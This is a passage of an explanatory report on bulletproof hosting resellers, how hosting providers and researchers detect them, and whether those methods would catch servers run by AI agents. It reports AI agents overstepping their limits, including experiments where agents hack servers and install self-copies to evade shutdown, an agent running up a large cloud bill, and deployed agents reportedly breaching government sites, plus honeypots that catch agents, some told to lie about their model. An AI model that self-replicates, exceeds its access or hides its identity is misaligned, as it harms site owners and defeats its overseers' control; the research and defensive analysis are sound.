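Media Land was also much easier to see in routing data because it had its own AS. A CESNET page shows that AS206728, registered as MEDIALAND-AS, announced the prefix 45.141.84.0/24. One address in that prefix was on a Spamhaus list in September 2025 and was named in 482 attack reports in one day. A score for the whole AS has a reasonable chance of exposing a network like this.

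The security company Analyst1 compared the Media Land database with some 200,000 leaked chat messages from the ransomware gang Black Basta. According to HEAL Security's *Inside the Leaks that Exposed the Hidden Infrastructure Behind a Ransomware Operation*, the gang had about 200 servers at Media Land. Its contact there said the servers were in a "private data center" and not on rented networks. The contact may have been trying to reassure a valued customer, but Media Land did have a subsidiary called Data Center Kirishi, which the United States sanctioned in November 2025.

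The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, from July 2026, describes allegations that Media Land had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States in addition to its own site. Intel 471 separately found yalishanda's customers at 19 hosting companies. Finding Media Land's own network would therefore have revealed only part of the operation. Neither Cimpanu nor HEAL Security reports how many of Media Land's servers had a visible tenant in WHOIS, so their accounts can't be used to check the 24% from MaxiDed.

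Black Basta's chats also show the customer's side of a MaxiDed-like arrangement. In September 2023 the gang had its leak site, administration panel and chat server at Hetzner, a large German hosting company. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025) concludes that the gang probably bought this hosting through VPSKot, which resold servers for cryptocurrency, and that Hetzner did not know who the real customer was.

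Flare judged that the gang used bulletproof hosts only marginally, which is hard to reconcile with 200 servers at Media Land. Flare looked most closely at servers from September and November 2023, so the gang may have rented many of the others later. Either way, the gang had some servers on a network that outsiders could identify and its most important ones at a provider that nobody could sensibly block.

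### A host with its own data centre

A second set of seized records came from a Dutch company that researchers and police had called bulletproof for years. Dutch financial investigators raided it in September 2020. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyses nine years of abuse reports from the company without naming it. The company had its own data centre and announced its own IP addresses, so outsiders could see far more of it than of MaxiDed.

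Bijmans and colleagues compared the host's routing history with those of three other hosts with bad reputations and three reputable Dutch ones. About 43% of its announcements lasted less than six months, which ASwatch would treat as suspicious, but the figure at the reputable hosts was higher, between 47% and 81%. Most of its prefixes were small, but so were most prefixes at two of the reputable hosts. The groups differed more clearly in how much address space they dropped each year, which was a large part for the bad hosts and little for the reputable ones. The comparison shows that single routing signs can easily mislead, although the researchers did not run ASwatch itself and seven companies are too few to judge it.

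The internal records also did not fully fit the company's reputation. It notified customers of 46% of the reports of child abuse material and other harmful content, but only 0.4% of the copyright complaints. It also reacted quickly when Spamhaus blocklisted its addresses. Bijmans and colleagues judged that the company did as little as it could without endangering its business, and they found no clear sign that it had set out to enable abuse. They argued that outsiders cannot establish intent from network data alone.

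### Was MaxiDed typical?

Spamhaus describes later hosts as typically relying on other companies' equipment, as MaxiDed did, but how they rent it greatly affects how easily they can be detected. Virtualine leased IP prefixes, which Recorded Future traced in routing data. MaxiDed's merchants rented individual servers from hundreds of providers, which is about the hardest arrangement to detect.

Nobody knows how common that arrangement is. The inside evidence covers a handful of hosts that police raided or hackers exposed, and these may have been more conspicuous than the rest. MaxiDed advertised on the open web, so the business was easy to find even though its servers were not. An operator who bought servers the same way but sold them only through private contacts would be less likely to end up in a study like this.

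## What can a hosting provider see that outsiders cannot?

A hosting provider knows which customer account rents each of its servers, so it can connect servers that look unrelated from outside. WHOIS showed no tenant for about three-quarters of the MaxiDed servers that Noroozian and colleagues sampled, but every provider still had an account for whoever was paying. The name on the account may be false, as it was in the 2016 test purchases.

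### What the provider's own records contain

When customers sign up, they give the provider a name, postal address, phone number and payment details, and the provider can also see the IP address they are applying from. Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) advises companies to keep these details for every customer they evict and check new applications against them. Evicted customers often come back with a new name and postal address but the same email address, or apply from the same IP address. Some companies told Spamhaus that half of their new subscriptions were fraudulent, usually paid for with stolen cards or hacked PayPal accounts.

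A hosting provider can link open accounts by comparing their payment details. If one payment card funds five accounts, they probably have the same owner. Outsiders have to infer such links from domains that move between servers or server keys that appear on more than one server.

A reseller with its own abuse contact in WHOIS may intercept complaints, but if WHOIS doesn't list the reseller, complaints go to the provider. Providers are therefore likely to receive the most evidence about the resellers that are hardest to see from outside.

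Providers can also keep traffic-flow records, which show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. Spamhaus noticed that some criminals signed up repeatedly under stolen identities but kept using the same hidden server behind their rented ones. A provider that knows the hidden server's address can recognise a returning customer as soon as the newly rented server connects to it, before anyone complains. This stops working if the customer moves the hidden server.

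Frequent requests for new addresses are another clue. A reseller whose addresses land on blocklists has to ask for replacements, or cancel the servers and order others. An honest customer may also ask for a replacement, for instance if a previous tenant gave the address a bad reputation. Several requests from one account, each a day or two after a new listing, would be harder to explain. No published test shows how well this signal works.

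### Counting complaints by account

Suppose a provider rents out 100,000 servers with one address each, and 0.2% of ordinary servers draw a complaint each month. One account belongs to a reseller with 54 servers, the rough average estimated earlier for MaxiDed's 15 main providers. In one month, sixteen of the reseller's servers draw one complaint each.

| | Complaints sorted by address | Complaints sorted by account |
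|---|---|---|
| Reseller | 16 addresses with one each | One account with 16 |
| Other customers | About 200 addresses with one each | About 200 accounts with one each |

The reseller's 16 complaints look just like the other 200 when sorted by address, but they stand out when sorted by account. At 0.002 complaints per server, an ordinary customer with 54 servers should expect about 0.11 complaints. If complaints were independent, the chance of such a customer receiving three or more would be about 1 in 5,000.

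Complaints about a customer's servers are not fully independent, because one software flaw can expose all of the servers. The provider must also account for the customer's size. An honest reseller with 2,000 servers should expect four complaints a month, so a fixed limit of three would often flag it.

MaxiDed's records suggest that this method could have worked at its larger providers. Providers closed roughly a fifth of its servers early. At that rate, a merchant with 54 servers at one company would have had about 11 of them closed early on a single account. But most of MaxiDed's providers hosted only a handful of its servers, too few to form a pattern unless the companies pooled their data.

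A reseller can also split its servers across accounts. If the 54 servers were spread across 18 accounts, each account would have three servers and about one complaint. The provider would then have to discover that the accounts belonged to the same reseller.

### Funnull's many accounts

Amazon and Microsoft faced this problem with Funnull, a Chinese content delivery network (CDN). A CDN relays visitors' traffic to its customers' websites through servers around the world. Funnull's customers ran fake trading platforms, phishing pages that imitated luxury brands, and gambling sites that the security company Silent Push associates with money laundering.

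Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* (January 2025) counted more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft took most of them down within a few weeks, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones. In December 2024, the two companies supplied nearly 40% of the addresses in Funnull's network.

Silent Push found the addresses through public DNS data, using CNAME records, which make one domain name an alias for another. A Funnull customer's domain was an alias for a name under fn03.vip, which was an alias for a name under fnvip100.com, which pointed to the rented addresses. Anyone could collect the current addresses by repeatedly looking up the fnvip100.com name. Following the aliases in the other direction led to more than 200,000 host names in a few weeks.

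Outsiders could see a connection that the providers apparently missed. Silent Push believes Funnull used "IP mules", people who opened or acquired cloud accounts without revealing who the accounts were for. If those accounts had no payment or contact details in common, they would have looked like many small, unrelated customers in Amazon's records. Silent Push thought the only other way to connect them was to check whether newly rented addresses appeared behind Funnull's aliases.

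Amazon replied that it was already suspending the accounts before it saw the report. It said that the customer obtained servers by fraud and never paid for them, so Amazon lost money and had no reason to ignore the abuse. Amazon also complained that Silent Push had not used its abuse-reporting channels and that it first heard of the research from a journalist. Microsoft told Krebs on Security (2025) that it enforces its policies when it detects violations, and encouraged people to report suspicious activity.

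Amazon's reply is more convincing about its motives than about its detection. It referred to fraudulent accounts "that we now know were linked to the activity", which suggests that it had closed them one at a time without recognising a common customer. Zach Edwards of Silent Push made the same criticism to Krebs on Security. But Silent Push could not see Amazon's internal records, and it sells data on criminal infrastructure, so it benefits from showing what cloud providers miss. Its own figures show that the providers eventually found nearly all of the addresses.

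Amazon also argued that blocking an abusive cloud address is no harder than blocking any other. That is true of the blocking itself, but Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told Krebs on Security that a single cloud address can host thousands of domains. He also doubted that fast takedowns would be enough, since an attacker may need a server for only an hour.

The United States sanctioned Funnull in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (April 2026) reported new Silent Push findings that the criminal network behind Funnull was still using mules to get accounts at large cloud providers.

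*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined roughly 1.36 million attack domains and found that major clouds and CDNs ranked highest among networks by number of domains. These companies host a large part of the web, so they would probably top that ranking even if they were careful. The study also argues that abuse-report forms cannot keep up with this volume, and it calls for automated takedowns coordinated with security researchers.

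### Do providers look?

Many hosting companies monitor their servers to keep them running, and find abuse only incidentally. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries, conducted between August 2024 and June 2025. Companies with their own hardware typically tracked network activity, memory and other resource use, and often did not notice a hacked or malicious site that stayed within its normal limits.

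Almost all the interviewees said they would remove phishing pages, malware or illegal content once they knew about it. Few did more, which they blamed on the number of tickets and on low prices that don't pay for much staff time. In one business unit, about 50 employees served hundreds of thousands of customers. Most companies had no formal procedure for handling reports and left decisions to individual employees. Such a company can close every ticket correctly without noticing that many of them concern the same customer.

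Resellers add another obstacle. One managed hosting company said that many of its resellers did not allow it to touch their products, so it did not interfere. A small server company that rented all its infrastructure and owned no addresses received abuse reports only through its own provider.

These interviews are indirect evidence about bulletproof resellers. Stivala and colleagues asked mainly about reports of vulnerable websites, not about customer vetting, and did not check the answers against company records. They also left out dedicated servers, which MaxiDed sold alongside virtual ones. Companies that agreed to an interview may be more conscientious than the rest.

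Other provider accounts are also consistent with overloaded staff. *Spam Wars* (Anfalovas, 2024) describes how abuse reports at the leasing broker IPXO rose as it leased out more addresses. Most reports concerned spam, and resolving them took a long time and often failed. Spamhaus listed the company's addresses faster than IPXO could clear them. In 2020, an operator wrote on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for North American network operators, that customers who enable other people's abuse are a far bigger problem than direct abusers, who are easier to spot and much easier to disconnect.

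There is no known 2026 study of how hosting companies vet their customers. The closest evidence is Bijmans and colleagues' study of the Dutch host that did as little as it could about abuse.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In November 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance for internet providers and for organisations that defend their own networks. The table shows how far its main steps apply to a reseller inside a legitimate provider.

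| Recommendation | Effect on a hidden reseller |
|---|---|
| Vet new customers | Makes it harder to rent servers |
| Keep a list of "high confidence" malicious addresses, ranges and networks | Covers only addresses that someone has already identified |
| Compare traffic with a normal baseline | Can reveal a suspicious server, and the provider can look up its tenant |
| Filter traffic to and from listed addresses | Makes the servers less useful but does not evict the tenant |
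| Share findings with other organisations | Could connect one reseller's servers at several providers |
| Agree on a code of conduct between internet providers | Puts pressure on upstream providers that keep bad tenants |

Vetting is the step that most directly concerns resellers. The agencies suggest collecting proof of identity, company details and bank information, for example by having the customer make a one-cent payment. They also repeat Spamhaus's advice to reverse the usual phone check. Criminals can use disposable numbers that receive messages but cannot send them, so the provider should show applicants a code and have them send it from their phone. This would stop applicants who use such numbers, but perhaps not the researchers' invented reseller, who had a working phone number.

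The code of conduct could require every participating company to block a network's malicious address ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The companies would then ask the network or its carrier to confirm that the abusive customers had gone, and repeat the block if nothing had changed. They could write these terms into their traffic-exchange contracts. The threat of blocking works best against an operator with its own network. It could also push a large provider to evict a reseller, but only after someone had mapped the reseller's addresses.

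The guidance warns about resellers but does not tell providers to count complaints by account, link accounts or watch for replacement requests. The agencies hope that filtering will force criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests. If it does, those providers will have more criminals to find among their customers.

### Would mandatory identity checks help?

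The United States has proposed compulsory identity checks but has not adopted them. An executive order of January 2021 called for a rule, and the Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft three years later. The draft would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run a Customer Identification Program, collecting enough information to tell whether each customer is foreign and verifying the identity of those who are. In May 2026 the policy database AGORA still listed the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal.

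A narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It would allow restrictions on remote use of export-controlled technology such as advanced chips, so it would do little about someone who rents an ordinary web server.

The European Union does not impose a general duty of this kind on hosting companies. Its Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content, but that requirement concerns what is on a server rather than who rents it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, quoted by Krebs on Security in January 2025, noted that no American ally had announced a similar identification rule and that American companies might therefore lose business to foreign competitors.

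Cloud companies opposed the American proposal, arguing that it would be very expensive and that sophisticated criminals would defeat it with fake identities, The Record reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes to deter abuse through good security practice, which it expected to work better than identity checks. The draft would exempt companies with such a programme. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked for clearer instructions on how to qualify.

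Funnull's stolen and fraudulent accounts support the objection about fake identities. An identity check at sign-up does not stop a criminal who later takes over the account of a customer who passed it. Spamhaus warned in 2012 that some criminals also submit stolen or forged passports. Still, a check can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. MaxiDed's margins were thin, and a merchant who had to buy a convincing identity for every few servers might have found the business unprofitable.

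The Chamber is probably right that watching customers' behaviour would catch more resellers, because 16 complaints about one account are suspicious whatever name is on it. But a voluntary programme helps only if companies monitor that behaviour, and the interviews suggest that many have little time to do so.

### The cost of acting on a flag

Evicting a reseller also cuts off the reseller's customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 reseller accounts, of which ten are bulletproof hosts. An alarm catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 honest resellers. If each honest reseller has 50 customers, immediately suspending every flagged account would take about 1,000 innocent customers offline along with the nine bulletproof hosts.

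Spamhaus recommends that a provider cut off an IP address as soon as it receives a credible report of spam, malware or botnet activity, and keep it offline until the customer explains. This does little harm when the address belongs to a single fraudulent server, but on a shared server it takes hundreds of websites offline because one was hacked.

Filters can also block legitimate traffic. CISA and its partners warn that ordinary CDN behaviour can look like a criminal network rotating its addresses. They advise companies to record when and why they created each filter, review the list regularly, and remove addresses that have passed to legitimate users. They also advise letting people who are blocked find out why and ask for a correction. The guidance has no equivalent appeal for customers whom a provider rejects or evicts. The only safeguard it mentions for them is a reminder to obey privacy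 law when collecting identity data.

Criminals often sign up with stolen identities, so a blocklist of evicted customers will contain the names and addresses of their victims. If providers share the list, a person whose identity was stolen once may be unable to rent a server anywhere. Spamhaus tells companies to check their data-protection law before creating such a list, even for internal use.

The civil-liberties objection also applies when the records are accurate. Some of Spamhaus's advice would exclude people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a dissident who signs up through the Tor anonymity network or pays in cryptocurrency. Passport copies are valuable to thieves and to governments that want to know who runs a website that criticizes them. Traffic-flow records can reveal who visits that website, even though they omit the contents of the traffic. Spamhaus's suggestion that customers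 from high-fraud countries pay for six months in advance would burden honest customers because of where they live. A provider can reduce these harms by starting with complaints and account histories, which it already has, and asking for documents only when those look suspicious.

A provider has less incentive to act against a reseller that pays. Amazon had good reason to remove Funnull's accounts if it never received money from them, but MaxiDed's merchants paid for their servers. At the $79 a month that ColoCrossing charged in 2016, 54 servers would bring a provider about $4,300 a month, while other people bear the damage from phishing or ransomware.

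Spamhaus tries to strengthen the provider's incentive to act by extending its blocklist to more of the provider's network. It reported in June 2026 that even the most stubborn companies eventually drop their rogue customers under this pressure, and that criminals then warn each other away from those companies. Spamhaus was describing its own method and gave no figures. It also described companies that set up a decoy internet provider to keep serving the bulletproof host while their main brand stays clean. Wider listings put pressure on a provider partly by making its innocent customers' addresses less usable, so they cause some of the same harm as a wrongful eviction.

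A provider that is unsure about a reseller can take milder steps, such as refusing replacement addresses, limiting new servers until old complaints are resolved, or making the reseller identify and remove the customer responsible. An honest reseller can comply easily, but a bulletproof host would have to stop shielding its customers from complaints, which is the service it sells.

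## Would these methods flag a server run by an AI agent?

These methods detect abuse and the address blocks it comes from, but they don't identify who or what runs a server. They would flag a server run by an AI agent if the agent did visible harm or the server was in a block with a bad record. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. An AI-run tenant is a rented server run by such an agent rather than by a person.

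The published tests of FIRE, ASwatch, the sub-allocation classifier and BlockFinder did not include any server known to be run by an AI agent. MaxiDed's records end in 2018, before language-model agents existed. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test on AI-run servers. Without one, any answer is an inference from what each method measures, and a good experiment could overturn it.

### Three cases

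An AI-run tenant's visibility depends on what it does and where it rents:

- A noisy agent scans other networks, hosts phishing pages or attacks other machines.
- A quiet agent on a flagged host does none of this, but the host's other customers have given its addresses a bad record.
- A quiet agent on an ordinary host has neither problem.

The table shows which of them each method would probably catch.

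| Method | Noisy agent | Quiet agent, flagged host | Quiet agent, ordinary host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse score for a whole network | Barely changes the score | Yes, if the whole network scores badly | No |
| Routing classifier | No | Yes, if the host has its own suspicious routes | No |
| WHOIS and lease records | No | No | No |
| Blocklist of single addresses | Yes, once someone reports it | No | No |
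| Count of bad addresses per block | Only with other bad addresses nearby | Yes | No |
| Spamhaus's DROP list | Only in a listed range | Yes, in a listed range | No |
| Sub-allocation classifier | Only if its host names look suspicious | Yes, if the neighbours' host names do | Only by mistake |
| Provider's account records | Yes, through complaints | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Every "yes" in the middle column is guilt by association. The method would give the same result if the agent's server were switched off.

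### Scores, routes and registrations

A noisy agent hardly affects a whole network's score. If its address appears on one blocklist with a weight of 1, the BGP Ranking score of a provider with 100,000 addresses rises by 0.00001. FIRE would not count an agent that only scanned other networks, because none of FIRE's lists covers scanning.

ASwatch could flag a host that runs its own disreputable network, but it would reveal nothing about individual tenants because they have no routes of their own.

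WHOIS has no field for whether a person or an AI agent operates a server. An AI-run server would presumably be registered to whoever set it up, or under a false name. A tenant with one address is below ARIN's registration threshold of eight addresses, so it may have no entry at all. The test for leased space does not apply to a single server, because it ignores anything smaller than a /24.

### Lists of bad addresses

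Blocklists of individual IP addresses are the public method most likely to catch a noisy agent. If the agent scans thousands of networks, some network owners will probably report its address, and the report is the same whether a person, a script or a language model chose the targets. But listing can take time, and many abusive addresses are never listed.

Counting bad addresses by block works less well for detecting a single agent. At the background rate of 0.2% used earlier, about 40% of harmless /24s contain at least one listed address, so one listed agent would be unremarkable. Several listed agents in the same /29 would stand out.

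The DROP list could also catch a quiet agent, since it covers whole address ranges. A firewall that uses the list discards the agent's traffic along with the rest of the range's traffic, but the firewall's owner has no way of knowing that an AI agent ran one of the blocked servers.

### One server with no domains

The sub-allocation classifier can miss even a very noisy agent because it depends heavily on domain names. For example, an agent might rent one address in a provider's registered /28, which holds 16 addresses, and point no domain at it, while four neighbouring addresses have 12 host names between them.

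This block has enough host names to pass the classifier's filter, but more than 25% of its addresses must also appear in passive DNS. Only 4 of its 16 addresses do, which is exactly 25%, so the program drops the block. If a fifth neighbour launches a website, the share rises to 31% and the program scores the block, although the agent's server adds nothing to the share in either case.

The server also has almost no effect on the block's score, even if the agent attacks thousands of machines a day. Most of the features come from passive DNS, where the agent's address looks unused, and the others hardly depend on what one tenant does.

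If the provider had registered a separate block for the agent's server, that block would have no host names and the program would never score it.

The result changes if domains point to the agent's server. An agent that ran phishing pages and replaced their domains every day would increase host name turnover, as a human phisher would. Some providers also give every server a default host name, and the server's address appears in passive DNS if somebody looks up that name.

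BlockFinder might not do much better, because it too needs to know what services an address hosts.

If an AI agent's server draws complaints, the hosting provider can connect them to an account and check that account's other servers. An agent that runs on an ordinary host, draws no complaints and has its bills paid on time looks like any other small customer, and these methods would find it only by accident.

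### Can agents get and run their own servers?

Researchers were studying this possibility before agents could do all of it. In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests covering four skills: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But RepliBench scored the skills separately, so a good result did not show that a model could combine them.

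Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a web server with a planted weakness, steal the login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness. The table shows results for four of the ten models they tested and excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Hardware for the agent's own model | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 GPUs | 9 of 47 (19%) |
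| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 GPU | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | None, used over the internet | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None, used over the internet | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Qwen models copied themselves. GPT and Claude installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights stay with the companies that made them. Progress had been fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of its runs. However, the targets were easy, with one weakness each and no defences.

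The team also started Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent and its successive copies took over machines in the United States, Finland and India without human intervention.

Air and colleagues rented all four machines themselves, so the experiment does not show that an agent can open a hosting account. It does suggest that if such a chain occurred outside a laboratory, the accounts for the hacked servers would belong to honest customers, and a search by payment details would lead to victims. Passive DNS might not help either, because the attacks in the experiment did not depend on public domain names.

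In May 2026, an AI agent set up servers by itself, according to a second-hand account in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). A hobbyist had given it access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a volunteer network that people use to practise internet routing. The agent ordered five machines with 48 virtual processors each for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When the deployment hit errors, the agent repeated it and created duplicates each time. The bill reached $6,531 in about a day, though Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

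DN42's members noticed the heavy traffic and tried to intervene, but the agent ran until its operator saw the charges. The agent had been quite open about its plans, filing requests in the network's registry and joining chat channels to ask who wanted to opt out.

This agent was noisy, but public blocklists would probably have missed it, because DN42 mostly runs through private tunnels between its members. Amazon, or any provider in its position, could see the sudden spending, but an honest company launching a new product may also order many machines in one day.

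### Attackers who use agents

Criminals' agents are currently easy to notice. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that security testers designed for authorised break-ins and that attackers have adopted. The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

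The NCSC said that the frameworks work faster and search more exhaustively than human attackers without such tools, and that they cost little to run. It also said that defenders can easily detect them because they exploit familiar weaknesses and generate a lot of conspicuous activity, although future versions may be stealthier.

The noise appears in the target's logs, where a defender can see that an attack is under way and which addresses it comes from. Connecting those addresses to one tenant is as hard as before. If attackers rent their servers one at a time from many providers, as MaxiDed's merchants did, their use of agents does not make the servers easier to group.

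### Agents behind somebody else's address

Many of the agent incidents that came to light in 2026 had little to do with rented servers. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that visits web pages and checks them for threats. They found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that potentially came from agents, and linked at least some to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI oversight lab Transluce, graded their evidence as moderate or higher confidence but gave no error rate.

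The agents used urlquery to get around limits on their internet access. They also tried three times to hack organisations that published data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI confirmed all three incidents and that the agents had been assigned fairly mundane data collection.

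A method based on addresses would have pointed to the wrong party. When an agent sends a request through a scanning service, the request normally reaches the website from the service's address, so a complaint would go to the service or its hosting provider. The researchers instead relied on what was requested and when. The scans targeted many of the same data sources as earlier agent activity on a public wiki, and one distinctive pattern of requests dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity did.

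*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more incidents of this kind in a second service, the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt, including failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada.

Public records give an incomplete picture. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that the security company Asymmetric identified 55 targeted sites. In Asymmetric's own account, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) wrote that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data.

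Victims can sometimes establish more than outside researchers because they have their own websites' logs. The Transluce researchers saw no evidence that the three hacking attempts had succeeded. But Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. This may or may not have been one of the three incidents.

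Recognising an agent does not always reveal who is responsible for it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists such cases. One entry, on unusual searches of historical newspapers in October 2026, is marked "Model and operator unknown". Another describes how models from three companies tried to get past a US government website's bot checks during public benchmark tests. The people running a benchmark may have no criminal purpose, but a website operator who saw only the requests would have had good reason to report them.

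### Honeypots that recognise language models

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to detect the language model itself using honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attackers. They put decoys on ten addresses in several countries and hid instructions in the text that visitors saw, such as a request to enter an unusual command. A language model may follow such instructions, which an ordinary script ignores.

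A person could follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, but people need several seconds to read and type. Speed alone does not identify an agent, because most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds. The researchers counted a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it passed both tests.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents, or roughly one per million interactions. In one of the eight sessions, pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and the researchers thought the visitor was probably human. They did not know the true identity of any of the eight, so the false positive rate is unknown. The number of agents that ignored the hidden instructions is also unknown. The trial ended in early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how common such agents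 are now.

Newer models are better at rejecting hidden instructions, so Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) built decoys that ask for identifying information as part of a normal-looking service. One offers fake login keys for a group of electrical substations. To open a session, the visitor must state which model it uses. It must then write short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it gets the keys.

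The system identifies the model from the first plausible name the visitor gives, ignoring placeholders and the names of retired models that agents often borrow. If there is no such name, it compares the visitor's writing with samples from known models. It breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to distinctive sequences, and chooses the model whose samples are most similar.

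Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them in three harnesses. The stated name alone correctly identified the model in 84–90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Writing style alone did so in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Using both raised accuracy to 90–92%, even when the harness or the type of attack was new to the system.

A separate decoy identifies the harness from how it handles the agent's work. Some harnesses hide passwords and keys from the model, each in its own way, so the decoy leaks three fake credentials and records which ones the visitor uses. It also delays one answer for 150 seconds to see when the harness stops waiting, and checks whether requests arrive together or one at a time. The decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

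The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The accuracy of the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, and the accuracy of the combined method fell equally far because it accepts any plausible name. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

All these figures measure how well the decoys distinguish one attacking agent from another. Every visitor in the evaluation was an attacking agent, so the results give no false positive rate for people, ordinary bots or lawful agents. If a security firm's agent was probing a client's servers with permission and reached a decoy by mistake, it would probably identify itself as readily as an attacking agent.

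The visitor's address may be the most useful thing a decoy records for finding a tenant. A provider that received the address, the time and the likely model could look up the account and check whether its other servers had also visited decoys. Neither honeypot study describes such a system, and it would add evidence only about noisy agents, because a quiet agent has no reason to break into a decoy.

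### Traffic from using a model

Even a quiet agent has to query its model. If the model runs elsewhere, the rented server contacts the model's servers for each query. A hosting provider with traffic-flow records could look for these connections.

The closest research detects agents that visit websites rather than agents that run servers. Pasquini and colleagues describe a study by Lugoloobi and others that identified which of 14 models was controlling a web browser from the actions and timings that a website recorded. Two other groups distinguished agent software by its network and browser fingerprints. All of these studies used agents doing harmless tasks, so the signals they found would also match lawful customers' agents.

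Pasquini and colleagues left analysis of the raw network traffic to their decoys for later because a fair test would need agents on more varied machines and in more places. A hosting provider has the same problem, since a pattern that identifies an agent in one data centre might partly reflect the data centre rather than the agent.

Even a detector that perfectly identified servers running AI would not tell a provider which agents are unsupervised. Suppose a provider has 100,000 servers, of which 2,000 run lawful chatbots and coding agents, and five run agents that nobody is supervising. The detector would flag all 2,005, but only five of them, or 0.25%, would be the servers the provider was looking for.

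### Demand for GPUs

An agent whose model runs on the rented server usually needs a GPU. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The larger Qwen model used two H100s. Far fewer customers need such machines than need ordinary web servers, and a provider knows which accounts rent them.

Installing a model also causes a large data transfer. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine, and in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models. A provider could look for a new GPU server that receives tens of gigabytes and then runs at high load. But an honest company installing the same model would produce the same pattern. The agent and the company would probably both use vLLM, the widely used program that served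 the models in the experiment, so a software fingerprint would not tell them apart.

The experiments included no lawful customers for comparison, so they provide no false positive rate for this signal. The signal would also miss many agents. The DN42 agent ordered large machines without GPUs, and the agents based on Claude and GPT used their models over the internet.

In those cases the model company can see more than the hosting provider because it processes the agent's requests. It loses some of that advantage when attackers buy access through the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned, because it then sees the reseller's account instead of the customer behind it. Hosting companies have the same problem with bulletproof resellers.
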